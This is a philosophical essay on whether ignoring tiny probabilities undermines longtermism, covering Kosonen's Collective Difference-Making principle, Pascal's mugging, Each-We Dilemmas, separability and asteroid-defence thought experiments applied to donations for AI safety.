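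The day shift resembles Fanciullo's single machine, because either all the other organizers come forward or none do. Measuring help by a person's share of the work also repeats the mistake of sending a fifth rescuer to Parfit's mine. Nye and colleagues would instead measure help by how easily the act could have made the difference. A vote would still have a 50% chance of helping, but only to a degree of about 1 in 30 million. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 60 million, which is the vote's chance of deciding the election.

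Under the proportionality requirement, all these accounts therefore still depend on the marginal probability. A $10,000 gift to AI safety has an expected benefit of one ten-billionth of the value of the future, whether the donor gives out of fairness, solidarity or a wish to help. The accounts give someone who maximizes expected value no additional reason to make the gift. They do offer a new way to explain it, which Nye and colleagues think many people will find more persuasive.

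Their examples don't fully establish the requirement. They show that a contribution with a good chance of making a difference is better than one with none, but not that a contribution's value is proportional to that chance. Neither example involves a tiny probability, so someone who discounts such probabilities could accept both verdicts and still deny that a 1 in 10 billion chance provides any reason to contribute.

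### Which existential risk projects fit

Kosonen uses Nefsky's account to support both firing in the Asteroid case and working on existential risk, since in both it is open whether enough people will act. But Kosonen notes that Nefsky might not apply the account to the Asteroid case. In 2011 Nefsky wrote that a case in which each person has a tiny chance of triggering the result, whatever others do, "would not be a collective harm case".

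This doubt is reasonable because a missile that misses the asteroid contributes nothing, whereas a pint in the cart becomes part of what relieves the men. A crew helps only if its own shot hits, which has a 0.03% chance, so a crew that ignores chances below 0.1% will still stand down.

It would be different if the stations pushed the asteroid aside and at least 6,000 of the 10,000 pushes were needed. Suppose a crew thinks that any number of other stations, from none to 9,999, is equally likely to push. Its own push then has a 40% chance of being part of a successful effort, although it has only a 0.01% chance of being decisive:

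| Contribution | Chance of helping | Chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, if all 10,000 stations fire | 0.03% | 0.0015% |
| One push, if 6,000 are needed | 40% | 0.01% |
| An American vote, if the election is even | 50% | 1 in 60 million |
| $10,000 towards $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

The last row assumes all the money goes into one pool, so that every donor helps pay for whatever succeeds. Existential risk projects meet Nefsky's conditions if they combine many contributions and could fail without enough of them, as with a campaign for a treaty or a fund for a vaccine factory. Separate lines of research, any of which could succeed alone, are more like the missiles. A researcher whose line fails has helped only if the failure teaches the others something, while a donor who pays into a fund for all the lines has helped whichever one succeeds.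 A fund no longer meets the conditions once a large donor is certain to cover any shortfall, because it is then like the cart that Gates's machine will fill.

Someone who uses Condorcet's threshold could count the gift to AI safety by applying the threshold to the chance of helping. The measure that Nye and colleagues prefer allows this. It gives the donor a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping to a degree of 1 in 100,000, and a discounter ignores small probabilities, not small amounts of help. But this is suspiciously easy, because it redescribes the gift without changing what the gift does. To defend it, the discounter would have to show that a chance of helping matters even apart from any chance of changing what happens, and the worker's choice between the two shifts suggests that it doesn't.

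## From Pascal's mugging to Collective Difference-Making

The dispute about tiny chances reached existential risk work when critics called that work a Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007 for a technical problem, and Nick Bostrom popularized it with a short dialogue in 2009. A common rule for judging hypotheses halves their probability for each extra bit of information needed to state them, so twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But a few extra symbols can describe a number far larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A mugger can therefore raise the offer much faster than the rule lowers its probability. Yudkowsky later complained that people had begun to use the name for any charitable proposal with high stakes, whether or not its chances were low.

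Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement, answered the charge in 2012 in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*. He put the chance that one volunteer swings an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Wiblin had never heard anyone reject volunteering just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may doubt that the candidates differ enough to make it worthwhile. He guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only ten to a hundred times smaller, and that the payoff would be far larger. He saw no point between the two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value.

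Past vote totals give some guide to the volunteer's chance, but the figure for a career is a guess that Wiblin asked readers to accept for the sake of argument. One reader warned that such guesses give only an upper bound, because the true probability can be arbitrarily lower if they leave something out.

Wiblin's other argument doesn't depend on the guess. Suppose a project gives one person a 1 in a million chance of an enormous payoff. Someone who uses Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 should refuse it. A hundred people considering the same project together have a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so they should accept it. This is strange, as Wiblin noted, because the group's project consists of the same hundred efforts that its members should each refuse. He concluded that people need a better answer to Pascal's mugging than a threshold. He didn't conclude that anyone should adopt the group's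 probability, but a reader came closer to that idea by replying that the relevant group was everyone who could do the same work and might one day join the cause.

Yudkowsky proposed judging an effort as a whole. In 2013 he argued that if a project has a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should put a lot of effort into it. When a large effort either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar necessarily adds only a tiny probability of success, but he denied that this makes the effort a Pascal's wager. In his view, it would be one only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. He still thought people should use marginal estimates to choose between two projects that both need money. Using different estimates for these two questions is sensible, and a good moral code might include a similar division. But it doesn't explain why someone who distrusts tiny probabilities should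 look at the whole route instead of their own dollar.

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argued in 2022 that people don't normally treat odds of one in a million as a mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each takeoff. Skipping the plan before one flight would raise the risk of a crash by even less than one in a million, yet people admire pilots who make it. A discounter can reply that people admire the practice, which covers millions of flights a year, so the example doesn't show that they trust expected value at such odds for a single flight.

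The cautious estimate of a $10,000 gift to AI safety's chance of success is 1 in 10 billion, which seems "reasonably pascalian" by Gregory Lewis's standard. But he also suggested that a project should pass if its chance is at least one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. A billion-dollar fund passes because its chance is 1 in 100,000, so a donor can defend the gift as part of the fund.

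### One person's choices over a lifetime

Slicing causes problems even for one person. Gregory Lewis estimated that crossing a road without looking adds about 8 in a million to the risk of injury. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 can ignore that risk at every crossing. But if they cross this way once a day for 80 years, their chance of at least one injury is about 21%.

Defenders of discounting can answer this with the St. Petersburg game, which Bradley Monton uses as part of his case for discounting in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value, so the total is infinite, and a person who maximizes expected money should pay any price to play. Under Monton's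 threshold, only the first 50 lengths count, so the game is worth about $50. Under Condorcet's threshold, it is worth about $17.

Monton and Nicholas Smith, who defended a similar view in 2016, hold that a person should judge their own relevantly similar choices over time as a set. If the total probability is above the threshold, they shouldn't discount the probability on any single occasion. The pedestrian should always look, because a total probability of 21% is far too high to ignore.

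*Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies the idea to a series of trades, each of which makes a reward slightly less likely but vastly larger. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and each trade lowers the probability of the reward by 1 in 20,000. Someone who judges the trades separately will keep accepting them until they have almost no chance of winning anything. If they count the trades together, their combined loss of probability reaches the threshold after two trades.

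Kosonen points out that Monton and Smith assume rational people can commit themselves to what they will do later. A pedestrian who resolves to look both ways can expect to do so thousands of times, so the 21% is roughly the marginal probability of adopting that policy. But a donor can't make a resolution on behalf of 100,000 strangers. The reason for adding up one person's choices therefore doesn't apply to the choices of many people, and a discounter who wants to add those up needs a different reason.

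### The No Difference Argument

Kosonen took up the case of many people in the last chapter of her 2022 thesis, which became a working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). According to *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the working paper keeps the asteroid argument and the estimate for $1 billion. It doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or been revised since. The Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) includes a different paper, "Prudential Longtermism", by Kosonen and Johan Gustafsson.

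Kosonen asks whether discounting small probabilities undermines longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in deciding what to do now. She considers three arguments that it does. The first is that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to matter, which is hard to maintain given estimates such as Toby Ord's 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. The second is that the future is too small once we ignore unlikely prospects such as settling space. She replies that for longtermism to hold, humanity needs an expected lifespan of only 265 years in the case of AI safety, but 600 million in the case of asteroid detection. The third is the No Difference Argument, which she calls the strongest in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*.

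The No Difference Argument is that a donor's chance of deciding whether a catastrophe happens is so small that the donor should ignore it. Kosonen sets out the choice as follows for a $10,000 gift to AI safety:

| | Catastrophe whatever you do | Your gift decides | Safe whatever you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | about 99.9% |
| You give to AI safety | catastrophe | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |
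| You do nothing | catastrophe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

A discounter whose threshold is above 1 in 10 billion ignores the middle column, which makes the two rows identical. Giving to AI safety is then no better than doing nothing, except perhaps as a tie-breaker. Kosonen assumes that $10,000 worth of malaria nets saves two lives for certain, so the donor should buy nets. A gift to prevent pandemics is even easier to dismiss, since $10,000 lowers that risk by only 1 in 50 trillion.

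Kosonen first replies that discounters lack a satisfactory rule for dividing the possibilities into states like these. The second reply applies however they divide the possibilities, and concerns what happens when many people discount.

### When each does better and all do worse

In what Parfit calls an Each-We Dilemma, if each person does better by a theory's own standard, all of them together do worse by it. Discounting creates one in the Asteroid case. By the discounter's standard, each crew does better if it avoids the cost of firing, but 10,000 shots, which together have a 95% chance of saving the Earth, are much better than none.

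The crews all want the Earth to survive, unlike people in a prisoner's dilemma, who do badly because each wants something different. The crews also all accept the same theory. Appeals to expected value, such as Kagan's argument about shoppers, would normally solve a problem like theirs, but discounters have given up that solution.

Kosonen adds a case that applies to discounters who ignore improbable outcomes instead of improbable states. Suppose 10,000 asteroids are approaching, each with an independent 0.03% chance of hitting the Earth, and each of 10,000 stations can destroy a different one. A crew that ignores chances below 0.1% will ignore its own asteroid. If every crew does so, there is a 95% chance that at least one asteroid hits.

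Kosonen argues that discounters have to accept a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making to avoid such cases. Under this principle, people should take other people's choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible probability of making a difference. On one of her two readings, people choose a discounting threshold low enough that no Each-We Dilemma arises. The crews would need a threshold below 0.0015%, the probability that the last shot adds when all the others fire. Donors would need one below 1 in 10 billion if they give $10,000 each, and below 1 in a trillion if they give $100 each.

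On the other reading, people extend Monton and Smith's proposal and reason as if one person faced everybody's choices in turn. If the total probability is above the threshold, nobody should discount their own small probability.

On both readings, the group's probability only determines whether a person may ignore their own. A donor who learns that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 stops rounding the gift's own 1 in 10 billion down to zero. The donor multiplies that smaller probability, not the group's, by 10^14 lives and values the gift at 10,000 lives, so a discounter who accepts Collective Difference-Making will treat this gift exactly as someone who maximizes expected value does. The principle also avoids the mistake that would send a fifth rescuer to Parfit's mine, because it gives no weight to a contribution that adds nothing.

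The principle doesn't require anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. Kosonen imagines the mugger making his offer to a googolplex of people, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Their rewards all depend on whether he has magical powers, so the chance that anyone gets the reward stays tiny even if everyone pays. The crews' chances, by contrast, add up because one shot can hit when the others miss.

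Kosonen mentions four possible justifications for the principle or something close to it: Dietz's idea that reasons can belong to groups, Nefsky's idea that an act can help without making a difference, rule-consequentialism, and evidential decision theory. She doesn't discuss team reasoning here, although team reasoners also compare plans for a whole group.

### Either way

Kosonen keeps the justifications short because she thinks her conclusion holds even if all of them fail. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, donors should consider what they can achieve together, and a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk is too large to ignore. If the principle is implausible, discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas, which makes discounting implausible too. She concludes that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism in either case.

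Even if the principle is plausible, the conclusion requires the group's chance to be above the threshold. On the cautious figures, it is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. The conclusion also requires that whatever justifies firing at the asteroid justifies the donor's gift. Kosonen says in the interview that any solution to the collective action problem will block the No Difference Argument, but a solution that justifies firing may not justify the gift. On evidential decision theory, four linked stations were enough for a crew that ignores chances below 0.1%, but a donor who uses Condorcet's threshold needs about 69,000 linked gifts. A discounter could therefore accept the evidential justification and fire at the asteroid, but still buy malaria nets instead of funding existential risk work.

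Utilitarians who discount small probabilities have a more basic objection. They rank a person's options by how good the possible outcomes are and how likely each option makes them. The 95% chance comes from firing 10,000 shots, which no single crew has the option of doing. To take that chance into account, these utilitarians would have to add something to their theory, such as a concern for rules or for taking part in what a group does.

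If the principle is implausible, the argument depends on how damaging Each-We Dilemmas are. Budolfson thinks that every interesting kind of norm sometimes leads to collective failure, so a discounter might accept these dilemmas in order to avoid fanaticism. Kosonen's own thesis opens with a story about the harm fanaticism can do. Satan offers a coin toss to Pascal, who maximizes the expected number of happy days. If the coin lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads, but the reward for heads is so vast that Pascal keeps accepting. Satan makes similar offers on other planets, whose inhabitants also accept, until the universe is almost certain to contain no joy.

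Discounters would refuse Satan's offer and almost certainly be much better off. But Pascal can still claim that everyone made the best choice by their shared standard, individually and as a group. The crews that stood down can't claim this, because their own standard favored taking 10,000 shots over taking none.

How much a discounter has to accept depends on the threshold. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people has an independent chance, just below the threshold, of preventing a disaster, and all of them ignore it. Together they give up the following chance of success:

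| Threshold | Chance of success given up |
|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 55% |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 250,000 |

Monton can accept Each-We Dilemmas fairly comfortably, since humanity would lose at most a 1 in 250,000 chance of averting the disaster. But Monton's threshold doesn't exclude the $10,000 gift to AI safety. Anyone whose threshold does exclude it has to accept that, in the worst case, humanity could give up a better-than-even chance of survival. Kosonen's objection is therefore most serious for the discounters she needs to answer.

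Some discounters may care less about the size of a probability than about the evidence for it. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that such concerns about evidence sometimes justify rounding small probabilities down to zero. Such a discounter could fire at the asteroid if engineers had tested the missiles thoroughly, because the 0.03% probability would then be well supported. This avoids the Each-We Dilemma, but it doesn't help the No Difference Argument. Greaves and MacAskill got the donor's 1 in 10 billion by scaling down their estimate for $1 billion, so the smaller figure has nearly the same support as the larger. Evidence too weak for a donor to rely on would therefore be too weak for a foundation as well.

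Even if Each-We Dilemmas refute discounting, they don't support the collective view, because that part of Kosonen's argument starts by supposing that Collective Difference-Making is implausible. A donor who gives up discounting may go back to maximizing expected value, which counts the 1 in 10 billion chance, like every other probability, without reference to a group. Or the donor may try another way to avoid fanaticism, such as bounded utilities, which cap the value of an outcome. With a low enough cap, malaria nets could still be the better choice. Kosonen's argument is a good defence of longtermism against most discounters, but it gives people who don't discount no reason to consider the group's probability.

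### Rio and Renzo

Greaves and colleagues found a similar collective failure among people who are risk-averse about the difference they themselves make. In their example, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project is certain to save two lives but also does a small harm, say the equivalent of losing a tenth of a life. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Each donor prefers the safe project because it makes their own effect more predictable. Together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good, although they would have been certain to save four lives if both had chosen the risky project.

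Greaves and colleagues say that preferences lead to "strong collective defeat" if even people who agree on the probabilities can face a case where, for every Nash equilibrium, another combination of choices turns out at least as well whatever happens, and sometimes better. They prove that people who maximize expected value with the same values and beliefs can't be in this position. Such people agree on the expected value of each combination, so nobody can gain by departing from the best one, which is therefore an equilibrium.

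The original Asteroid case doesn't quite meet this definition, because all 10,000 shots might miss, and then the crews would have done better to save their missiles. A modified case does meet it if the asteroid is equally likely to take any of 10,000 paths, and each station covers a different path and never misses. Whatever the others do, each crew then has a 0.01% chance of being the one that can stop the asteroid, so a crew that ignores chances below 0.1% doesn't fire. If no crew fires, the asteroid is certain to hit, but if they all fire, they are certain to stop it. Greaves and colleagues remark in a note that ignoring tiny probabilities leads to problems very similar to those of risk aversion, and cite Kosonen's chapter.

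They draw a more limited conclusion than Kosonen does. In their view, a truly benevolent person wouldn't have preferences that lead to strong collective defeat, since benevolence is a virtue because of the good it normally does, including when many people have it. They admit that this argument isn't fully conclusive, and they don't call a desire to make a difference morally inappropriate. A discounter could accept their conclusion, admit to caring about something besides how good the world is, and keep discounting.

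Greaves and colleagues also consider a collective remedy. If Rio and Renzo were averse to risk in the difference they make together, both would choose the risky project, and strong collective defeat couldn't occur between them. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include just these two people and not everyone. They suspect that this question leads back to ordinary benevolence, a concern for how good the world is, no matter who makes the difference.

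## Which group, and how much can it achieve?

Greaves and colleagues asked why Rio and Renzo should count only each other as the group. Anyone who relies on a group's probability has to answer that question, because what each member should do can depend on the group's size. Suppose there are three defence stations, each with a 0.03% chance of stopping the asteroid, and the crews ignore chances below 0.1%. Together they have a 0.09% chance, so all three crews stand down even if they accept Collective Difference-Making, Kosonen's principle that people should consider what the group can do. If a fourth station opens on the other side of the world, the group's chance rises to 0.12%, and all four crews should fire.

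Each crew's shot adds less to the Earth's chance of survival as the group grows. A lone shot adds 0.03 percentage points, while the last of 10,000 adds 0.0015. A crew that pools chances in this way therefore fires as one of 10,000 but stands down when it is alone, even though its shot would add more then. A crew that maximizes expected value fires in both cases.

### Who counts as a member

Kosonen asks whether the group includes small children, animals, AI systems or intelligent aliens, and considers two ways to decide. One is evidential decision theory's answer, to count people in proportion to how similar they are to you. The other is to count the people who are engaged in a joint endeavour with you. The two answers differ for many of the people a donor might want to include:

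| | Similar to you | In a joint endeavour with you |
|---|---|---|
| A small child | No | No |
| A donor to the same fund who reasons quite differently | Hardly | Yes |
| Someone in 2150 who carries on the work | If they reason as you do | If you both mean to serve the same project |
| A like-minded crew on a distant planet | Yes | No |

The second answer is better for estimating what a group can achieve, since a donor with different reasons can help prevent a catastrophe on Earth and a like-minded alien can't. But someone who is still deciding whether to give hasn't joined the endeavour yet. If only members may use the group's probability, the people who can use it no longer need a reason to join. It would be more useful to count everyone who is prepared to work towards the same result, as Regan's theory does.

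In the comments on *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, its author tentatively suggests counting everyone who takes the same action, even on a different scale. Who belongs to the group then depends on how one describes the action. On Kosonen's figures, and assuming linear returns, spending $1 billion on pandemic prevention lowers the risk of extinction by only 1 in 500 million. Someone who uses Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 will ignore a chance that small. But if the action is "funding existential risk work", the same donors belong to a group that also spends $1 billion on AI safety, and the two budgets together lower the risk by an amount well above that threshold.

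This problem arises in the essay's own example, "Goofus the Independent Alignment Researcher", whose work lowers the risk by 1 in 10^20. The author is comfortable ignoring such a small chance, yet would count a $10 gift that is part of humanity's plan to spend $1 trillion. Goofus works on AI safety too, so it isn't clear why he isn't part of the plan.

One could require the pandemic donors to pass the threshold by themselves, because the larger group would lose only a 1 in 500 million chance without them. But a single donor is also part of the group, and applying the same test to that donor brings back the marginal probability. Anyone who proposes a rule against counting a larger group's chances as one's own has to explain why it applies to smaller groups but not to individuals.

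Another commenter worried about groups growing without limit. Suppose 8 billion people each choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million risk of something agonizing, and all of them ignore risks that small. About 8,000 people will suffer agony, although everyone agrees this is worse than 8 billion trivial inconveniences. To prevent this, people would have to add up everyone's risks. The commenter asked whether people could stop there or would have to include every decision that might help or harm any sentient being. In a big universe, including them all would amount to maximizing expected value again.

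The essay's author replied that the 8,000 are just unlucky if each person risks only their own agony, but was more inclined to add up the risks if each person's choice endangers someone else. This distinction would favor existential risk work, since most of the people at risk are not the ones deciding. The commenter found it very strange to treat a risk to someone else differently from the same risk to oneself, and this objection seems right for an impartial altruist.

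### Asteroids on other planets

Including distant people also conflicts with separability, the principle that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on parts of the world that neither option affects. Most people find this principle obvious. Philosophers have used it to argue against the view that a world is better the higher its average welfare, because on that view the value of having a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

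Collective Difference-Making violates separability, and Kosonen shows what happens if one tries to avoid this. In her case "Asteroid 2", each of many planets has an asteroid heading for it and one station with a tiny chance of stopping that asteroid. Suppose there are 10,000 planets and each station has a 0.03% chance. Crews that ignore chances below 0.1% and consider only their own planet all stand down, and every planet is lost. If they had all fired, they would have had a 95% chance of saving at least one planet and would have saved three on average.

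The crews can escape this Each-We Dilemma by counting each other. But then, if an astronomer reports that the other planets are uninhabited, the crew on Earth has a reason to let the asteroid hit, even though their shot still has a 0.03% chance of saving the Earth. According to Kosonen, counting fewer people creates more Each-We Dilemmas, while counting more people makes separability fail more often. Counting only people alive now would avoid some strange results but could create an Each-We Dilemma between generations.

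A defender of the principle can reply that separability must fail in some cases anyway. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

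The proof uses a version of the St. Petersburg game, lottery W, in which the prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on are happy lives instead of dollars. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome, so their prizes are 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is better than X and better than Y by stochastic dominance.

Now add a bonus coin that links X and Y. If it lands heads, X produces one life and Y produces twice the result of W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap results. Each keeps its original probabilities, but together they always produce twice the result of W. Separability implies that W here and a second W in a distant galaxy, decided by the same tosses, are better than X here and Y there. But both pairs produce the same number of lives however the coins land, so neither can be better.

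Russell's result doesn't excuse "Asteroid 2", though, because the proof needs lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and the crews face only finitely many. Separability restricted to finite cases is consistent with stochastic dominance. Russell doubts that anyone can justify the finite version without also justifying the full one, and thinks the contradiction should make people less confident in both versions. Capping how good each galaxy can be would also preserve full separability, but anyone who accepts such a cap can already avoid fanaticism without ignoring small probabilities.

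Hayden Wilkinson's work supports a better reply. *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt. The later *Egyptology and Fanaticism* responds to Russell by restricting separability to distant events that are statistically independent of one's options. This rules out the linked lotteries, and the restricted principle appears consistent with stochastic dominance.

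Stochastic dominance leads to fanaticism if facts about ancient Egypt are irrelevant to the choice. Suppose a long shot has a higher expected value than a sure benefit, and we add to both the same independent uncertainty about how much value there was in ancient Egypt. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot has at least as good a chance as the sure benefit of reaching any given total value, and a better chance of reaching some totals. The long shot is then better by stochastic dominance. If Egypt is irrelevant, the long shot must also be better without the added uncertainty.

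So a discounter who accepts stochastic dominance has to reject even the restricted principle, whatever they think about groups. Collective Difference-Making may produce more violations, but it doesn't make discounters give up anything they could otherwise have kept. A person who maximizes expected value in "Asteroid 2" fires and can ignore the astronomer's report.

### Chances that depend on one fact

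However many people belong to the group, their efforts may all depend on the same fact. Let c be the chance that the problem can be solved at all, q the chance that one contributor solves it if it can be solved, and n the number of contributors. If the contributors' chances are otherwise independent, the group succeeds with probability

c × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches c but never exceeds it. With q at 0.03%, as in the Asteroid case, the group's chances are:

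| Contributors | If the problem is certainly solvable | If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.000003% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.0026% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.0095% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | just under 0.01% |

In the right-hand column, a crew that ignores chances below 0.1% should not fire, no matter how many others do. With Condorcet's threshold, 239 contributors would be enough.

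For a crowd facing one Pascal's mugger, the limit c is the chance that he has magical powers. For donors, c depends partly on the baseline risk, because nobody can prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen. If the risk from AI is 0.1% and there is a 10% chance that safety work could avert it, however much is done, even unlimited spending lowers the risk by less than 1 in 10,000. Someone who follows Buffon in ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 could then ignore the whole field. Multiplying the estimate for $1 billion by ten to get one for $10 billion leaves out this limit.

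Independent chances can also be too small to add up to a significant probability. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes a person who accepts one offer per second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion in all, each with a 1 in 10^21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. The chance that at least one offer succeeds is about 1 in 500 billion. But if 8 billion people did the same and all the chances were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 1.5%, far above Buffon's threshold.

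Kosonen accepts that, under her principle, people should not discount in cases like this, so it offers no protection against a large enough number of unrelated muggers. The best reply is that real muggers' claims would be related. If one man's claim to use magic is false, the others' very probably are too, so adding more muggers does little to raise the chance that any of them can do what he promises.

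### Guessing what strangers will do

Even when it is settled who belongs to the group, a person needs to know how many members face similar choices. Kosonen thinks this may be impossible to estimate. Many theories have trouble with unknown consequences, but she notices that a circularity may make the problem worse for her theory. Someone might think there is a tiny chance that countless others face choices like their own. Ignoring that chance makes the group small, which seems to justify ignoring it, while counting it makes the group's expected size huge, which seems to justify counting it.

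Suppose a crew believes there is a 0.05% chance that a million secret stations will fire too, and that otherwise its station is the only one. The expected number of other stations is 500, and 501 stations would have a 14% chance of stopping the asteroid. But 500 is only an average, and a group of that size is unlikely to exist. The crew should instead work out the chance of success in each possibility and then average those chances, which gives about 0.08%, below the 0.1% threshold. The circle therefore disappears, at least in this example. In the comments on *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, its author similarly recommends that a driver who doesn't know how long a journey will be consider the whole range of possible lengths before deciding about the seat belt.

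Kosonen also leaves open whether the others only have to face the choice or also have to act. If facing it is enough, a crew should fire because the group has a 95% chance, even when it knows that the other 9,999 crews are asleep. If they have to act, the group's chance is realistic, but a crew that expects everyone else to stand down will do so as well. All 10,000 crews may then stand down, each having correctly expected the others to do so. Such a crew needs a way to change what the others do, such as a radio, more than a principle about how to count them.

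People may also disagree about the odds. If half the crews think the missiles are duds, those crews won't fire, so a crew that trusts the missiles should leave the doubters out when it estimates the group's chance of success. It should also ask whether the doubters know something it doesn't.

### When a group makes things worse

Groups can cause catastrophes as well as prevent them, and considering a group's combined chance of causing one can give its members a reason to hold back. Suppose the asteroid has a 99% chance of missing the Earth, but each shot has a 0.001% chance of knocking it onto a collision course. The crews would enjoy firing for practice, and any crew that ignores chances below 0.1% will treat its own shot as harmless. If all 10,000 crews fire, there is about a 9% chance that they turn a miss into a hit. Firing could at best remove the original 1% risk, so crews that consider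 their combined effect will not fire.

Existential risk work can backfire too. One reader of Thornley's 2026 post on Pascal's mugging pointed out that small chances of averting an AI catastrophe come with small chances of causing one. According to this reader, most people in the field seem to think some respected projects increase the risk, but they disagree about which ones. Someone agreed in a reply that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe.

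This could change the verdict for a group as well as for an individual. Suppose $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 if all of it worked as intended, but 40% of the money goes to projects that raise the risk by as much per dollar as the others lower it. The net reduction is then 1 in 500,000, which no longer passes Condorcet's threshold. Donors who want to count the group's successes must also count its failures, including projects they would never have funded.

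Disagreement about which projects are harmful leads to what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the step happens if even one of them wrongly thinks it is a good idea. Suppose 20 research teams have each discovered a technique that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of concluding that publishing is safe. The probability that at least one team publishes is 64%.

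A team that thinks publishing is safe should therefore find out why the others have kept quiet, and be ready to accept their judgement. The relevant group is everyone who could have published. Counting only those who publish would leave out the teams that saw the danger.

A similar problem arises if every team can veto a valuable vaccine, because the most pessimistic team then decides for all of them. The teams will usually do better by comparing their evidence and deciding together than by letting the boldest or most timid team decide. A team that wants the best result for the group will sometimes contribute most by doing nothing, just as the fifth rescuer at Parfit's mine should save people elsewhere.

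### Options that nobody has

Michael St. Jules raised the utilitarian objection to Collective Difference-Making, that no single crew can fire 10,000 shots, in a comment on a *Summary* of Kosonen's paper. It applies to any welfarist consequentialist, who judges acts only by their effects on welfare. If the other 9,999 crews are going to fire, a crew that fires raises the chance of survival from about 95.022% to about 95.024%. If none of them are, it raises the chance from zero to 0.03%.

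St. Jules accepts that ignoring small differences in probability could still be a mistake, but he denies that the group's chance of success explains why. He considers two other explanations that a utilitarian might accept. One is that people should follow the procedures that would lead to the best outcomes if everyone followed them. He replies that he can't choose other people's procedures, and that he expects changing his own to meet this requirement would make outcomes worse by his current standards.

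He also mentions Mendola's argument that the requirement is too strong, since aliens or machines could harshly punish people for following any given theory, and so even ordinary consequentialism would fail it. St. Jules isn't entirely convinced, because a theory might still be better if it fails the requirement in fewer situations. That seems sensible, but it lets a discounter who expects most other people to fire regard the Asteroid case as one of the rare failures.

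The other explanation is evidential decision theory. St. Jules finds it plausible but doubts that correlations between people's choices matter enough unless they extend across a vast or infinite universe. He thinks we probably live in such a universe, so he considers longtermism plausible even for people who ignore small differences in probability. However, his reason has little to do with the other donors to a fund.

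In the comments on *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, its author gives a different defence of the group's probability, arguing that it shouldn't matter whether you give $1 million at once, give it in many $10 instalments, or add the last $10 to what 99,999 other people have given. The charity receives the same $1 million each time, but you can withhold the whole sum in the first two cases and only $10 in the third. A welfarist who compares available options therefore has good reason to treat the third case differently.

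One commenter there accepts that people should commit to wearing a seat belt, but sees no similar link between a typical individual and humanity's strategy on existential risk. The author answers that someone who judges every mile separately will never wear a seat belt, even if no decision influences any other. But a donor can't adopt a policy for strangers in the way that a driver, like Monton and Smith's pedestrian, can adopt one for their own lifetime.

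The objection is therefore strong against welfarists who treat the group's chance of success as a basic part of their theory. It has less force against people who think fairness or taking part matters for its own sake, although they still have to say how much it matters compared with the people a malaria net would save. It also doesn't apply to someone who can influence the group, such as a crew whose radio message might persuade others to fire, because those extra shots would be an effect of the crew's own action.
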